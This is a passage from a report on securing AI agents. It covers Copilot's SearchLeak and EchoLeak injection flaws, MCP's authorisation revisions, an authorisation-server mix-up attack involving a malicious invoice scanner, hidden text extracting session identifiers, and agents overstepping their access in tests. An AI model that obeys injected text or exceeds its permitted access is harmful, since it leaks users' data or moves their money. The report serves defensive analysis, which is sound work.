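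In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another flaw, SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that three linked bugs in Copilot's search could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files if the user clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, attributes SearchLeak to prompt injection combined with ordinary web security flaws. Microsoft has also patched this flaw.

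Three serious flaws in under two and a half years fit the claim that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. In July 2025, Microsoft said it responded to each report by looking for variants and protecting against the general class of problem, as well as fixing the reported bug.

The patches may still have made attacks harder. EchoLeak began with an email in the inbox and required no click, whereas SearchLeak required the user to click a crafted link. Copilot alone can't show whether a stricter design would have had fewer leaks, or whether researchers would have found as many in any product that so many businesses use.

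### Four revisions of MCP

Microsoft could repair Copilot by changing its own servers, but nobody can do that for MCP because thousands of developers have written their own software for it. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 without an authorisation standard. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, people initially ran MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent, on their own computers. Once companies offered servers over the internet, each server needed a way to check who was calling and what that caller was allowed to do.

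| Revision | Main gap it closed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Remote servers had no standard method of authorisation | Replaced the original connection method for remote servers |
| 18 June 2025 | A malicious server could obtain tokens meant for another | Removed batching, which the March revision had added |
| 25 November 2025 | New clients often depended on open, automatic registration | Little, because the older methods remained as fallbacks |
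| 28 July 2026 | A client could confuse one authorisation server with another | Removed sessions and the opening handshake |

The Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 in March, according to its change log (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The framework didn't suit every service. According to the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), developers had to build a fixed identifier into the client for some servers or ask users to register one themselves.

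According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change log, the June revision dealt with tokens that reach the wrong server by requiring the client to name the server it wants a token for, which gives each token a definite audience. The revision also let a server rely on a separate authorisation server, which Cisco's *What's New in MCP 2025-06-18* describes as a better fit for companies' existing login systems.

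The next problem was automatic registration. Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary* explains that an authorisation server had to let unknown clients register themselves through a public interface. Under the November revision, a client can instead publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its identifier. The proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Enable URL-based Client Registration*, kept the older methods available. A year after the launch, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) still made authorisation optional.

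### The July 2026 revision

The July revision made six changes to authorisation. The most important prevents a mix-up between authorisation servers. Suppose the assistant starts logging in to a malicious invoice scanner, which redirects the employee to the bank's login page. The employee approves, and the bank returns a code. The assistant's program still has the scanner recorded as the other party, so it sends the bank's code to the scanner.

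Under the new rules, the bank should include its identifier with the code, and the client must compare that identifier with the one it expected. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also forbids clients from reusing credentials with a different authorisation server.

The revision forced developers to rewrite a lot of code. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on the ad tech industry. But most of this work had little to do with security. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement presents the removal of sessions as a response to developers who wanted more reliable servers that were easier to scale. A protocol with perfect authorisation in 2024 might have needed the same rewrite.

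The compromises in the authorisation rules are better evidence that adding security late has drawbacks. An authorisation server "should" identify itself but doesn't have to, and clients need to check the identifier only if it is present. A client therefore remains open to the mix-up when a bank omits the identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, a future version is expected to reject such responses. The project has also deprecated automatic registration, but it will continue to work for at least a year. Rules like these keep existing products from suddenly failing, but they leave known gaps open for longer.

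Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the six changes adding MCP's missing checks introduced no fundamentally new ideas, and that OAuth systems had dealt with the same concerns for years.

By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. New versions take time to spread through so much software. In January 2026, two months after the November revision, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one.

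### What 5,200 servers used

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined what developers had built by October 2025. Skverer's team at the security company Astrix collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and used a language model to classify their README files, the instructions that accompany the code.

| Credentials described | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Static API keys or access tokens | About 53% |
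| OAuth | About 8.5% |
| Credentials of an unclear type | 26.4% |
| None | About 12% |

Among servers that used API keys, 79% simply read them from environment variables, settings that the computer passes to a program when it starts.

The survey has several weaknesses. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. A README can also differ from the code, and the language model had difficulty interpreting many of them. Even if every unclear case used OAuth, OAuth's share would be only about 35%, well below that of static keys. Astrix also sells products for managing such credentials and released a tool for the problem alongside the survey.

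Skverer blames the project's launch, when almost all the first sample servers used long-lived tokens or passwords. The project later corrected its examples, but thousands of developers had already followed the pattern. If Skverer is right, the survey is strong evidence that early habits persist after the examples are fixed.

Another explanation is that a static key in the survey might be consistent with the current standard. An MCP server often needs two kinds of authorisation, one for the agent that calls it and one for the service behind it, such as a map provider. MCP's revisions deal with the first. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so developers have to use API keys. The MCP specification also tells servers that communicate with a client on the same computer not to use its OAuth process.

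Static keys are also common outside MCP. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot can use them. The survey shows that insecure credentials were widespread a year after MCP's launch, but not how many developers would have chosen more secure ones if MCP had offered them from the start.

### When nobody knows what the product will become

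The history of MCP also supports the strongest objection to security by design, which is that designers can't secure a product before they know what it is for. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) describes the launch as a "little open-source experiment". If the maintainers had spent a year on authorisation for banks, they might have produced a careful standard that nobody used.

The maintainers' early guesses were also often wrong. They dropped batching after three months, and they redesigned an experimental feature for long-running tasks after developers had tried it in real products, so everyone who had adopted the first version had to migrate. An authorisation standard written in 2024 would probably have needed replacing too.

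This is a good reason not to settle details early, but it is a weaker argument against simple limits that don't depend on predicting features, such as denying any call that no rule permits or keeping long-lived keys out of sample code. The company already knows that its accounts assistant shouldn't pay accounts that aren't on file, even though it doesn't know what else the assistant will do next year.

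Defenders of MCP can also argue that gradual improvement worked. *MCP's First Year*, published by Astrix, the company behind the critical survey, credits the November 2025 and earlier revisions with addressing foundational problems that had kept large businesses away. Cloudflare's software supported the July 2026 revision on the day it came out.

The specification has clearly become safer, but that doesn't show how safe the servers are. The survey predates the last two revisions, so it can't show whether developers have since changed their credentials. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the US National Security Agency (NSA) still warned in its May 2026 guidance on MCP that adoption had outpaced the development of suitable safeguards.

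### Usefulness and better models

Strict designs can make an agent much less useful. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Fides completed about 40% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. A business may reasonably object to losing that much work to prevent an attack it has never experienced.

Stronger models reduce this drawback, as the later tests of CaMeL showed, and defences added afterwards have drawbacks of their own, as Chen and colleagues' four-layer combination showed. Designers can also adopt some restrictions and leave out others. A rule that limits payments to accounts on file blocks few genuine payments, whereas a ban on acting on anything in an email would make the accounts assistant useless.

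Another objection is that better models will make strict designs unnecessary. Successful attacks on the newest models have become much rarer, which may be enough for low-risk tasks. For bank payments, GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% failure rate over 15 attempts, with its safeguards on, is still too high.

Resistance to prompt injection also does not stop agents from overstepping when no one is attacking them, as some did at the UK AI Security Institute. Narrower internet access would have stopped them, whether or not the models could recognise a hostile document.

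### Built-in limits that need patches

Controls outside the model have bugs like any other software. EchoLeak bypassed a browser rule, and CaMeL's developers found two ways to leak data from their own design. New designs can also create new risks. Since MCP no longer has sessions, a server that needs to remember something can give the model an identifier to send back with its next call. The identifier is then in the context, where hidden text could lead the model to reveal it. A server that accepts the identifier as proof of permission will therefore need another fix.

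Security by design can't replace patching, but it can make patches more effective. If Microsoft removes an unsafe service from the approved list, no attacker can use that service, however they word the email. Retraining the classifier still leaves attackers free to try new wording until something works.

### What official and industry guidance asks for

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has promoted building security into ordinary software since 2023. Its Secure by Design campaign asks manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to eliminate whole classes of flaw. One of its alerts recommended parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy inside the model, so for agents the advice applies mainly to the software around the model. The campaign also supports patching, and companies that signed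 its 2024 pledge promised to get more customers to install security updates.

Guidance specific to agents followed in 2026. On 1 May, six agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026; CISA, 2026). In June, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, published a brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft also has guidance for teams building agents.

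| Guidance | What it asks of developers | What it asks of deployers |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's Secure by Design | Take responsibility for customers' security, remove classes of flaw, provide safe default settings | Choose suppliers that do this |
| The six agencies | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, set a clear instruction hierarchy, use layered defences | Avoid broad access, begin with low-risk tasks, expand in stages, monitor, keep people in charge |
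| Frontier Model Forum | Anticipate how others will use the model, defend it against injection and poisoned memory | Use sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and checks on inputs and outputs, with logs where appropriate |
| Microsoft | Expect some injections to succeed, assess the risk while designing the system | Grant short-lived privileges, have a person verify risky actions |

GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes what the agencies ask developers to do. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* and Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance* cover the agencies' advice to deployers.

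The documents agree that a company should expect the model to fail sometimes and limit the damage in advance. They differ more over who should do the work. CISA's campaign puts most of the burden on manufacturers. The Forum calls security a shared responsibility, but it lists the firmest controls, such as sandboxes and least privilege, under deployers. This division suits the model developers that belong to the Forum. It also makes practical sense, because only the company using an accounts assistant knows which suppliers it should pay. But a small firm that rents its assistant probably can't build a policy gateway, so the vendor would have to supply one and let the firm set the rules.

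The Forum's brief also discusses a proposal to stop an agent from having all three parts of Willison's trifecta at once. For the accounts assistant, that could mean allowing outgoing email only to approved recipients. This would make payroll data harder to steal, but it wouldn't stop the invoice fraud, which requires no private data or email. The brief recommends weighing such restrictions against the agent's usefulness, but reports no experiments of its own on this tradeoff.

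The government agencies are more cautious. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature. An assistant that can send £4,200 in one call, perhaps irreversibly, is not a low-risk place to begin. Following this advice, the company would first have the assistant prepare payments for an employee to release. It could then let the assistant pay small invoices from suppliers on file, and raise the limit as it gained experience. Limits that were too tight would delay some invoices, whereas a company that patches after an attack finds out where its limits were too loose by losing money.
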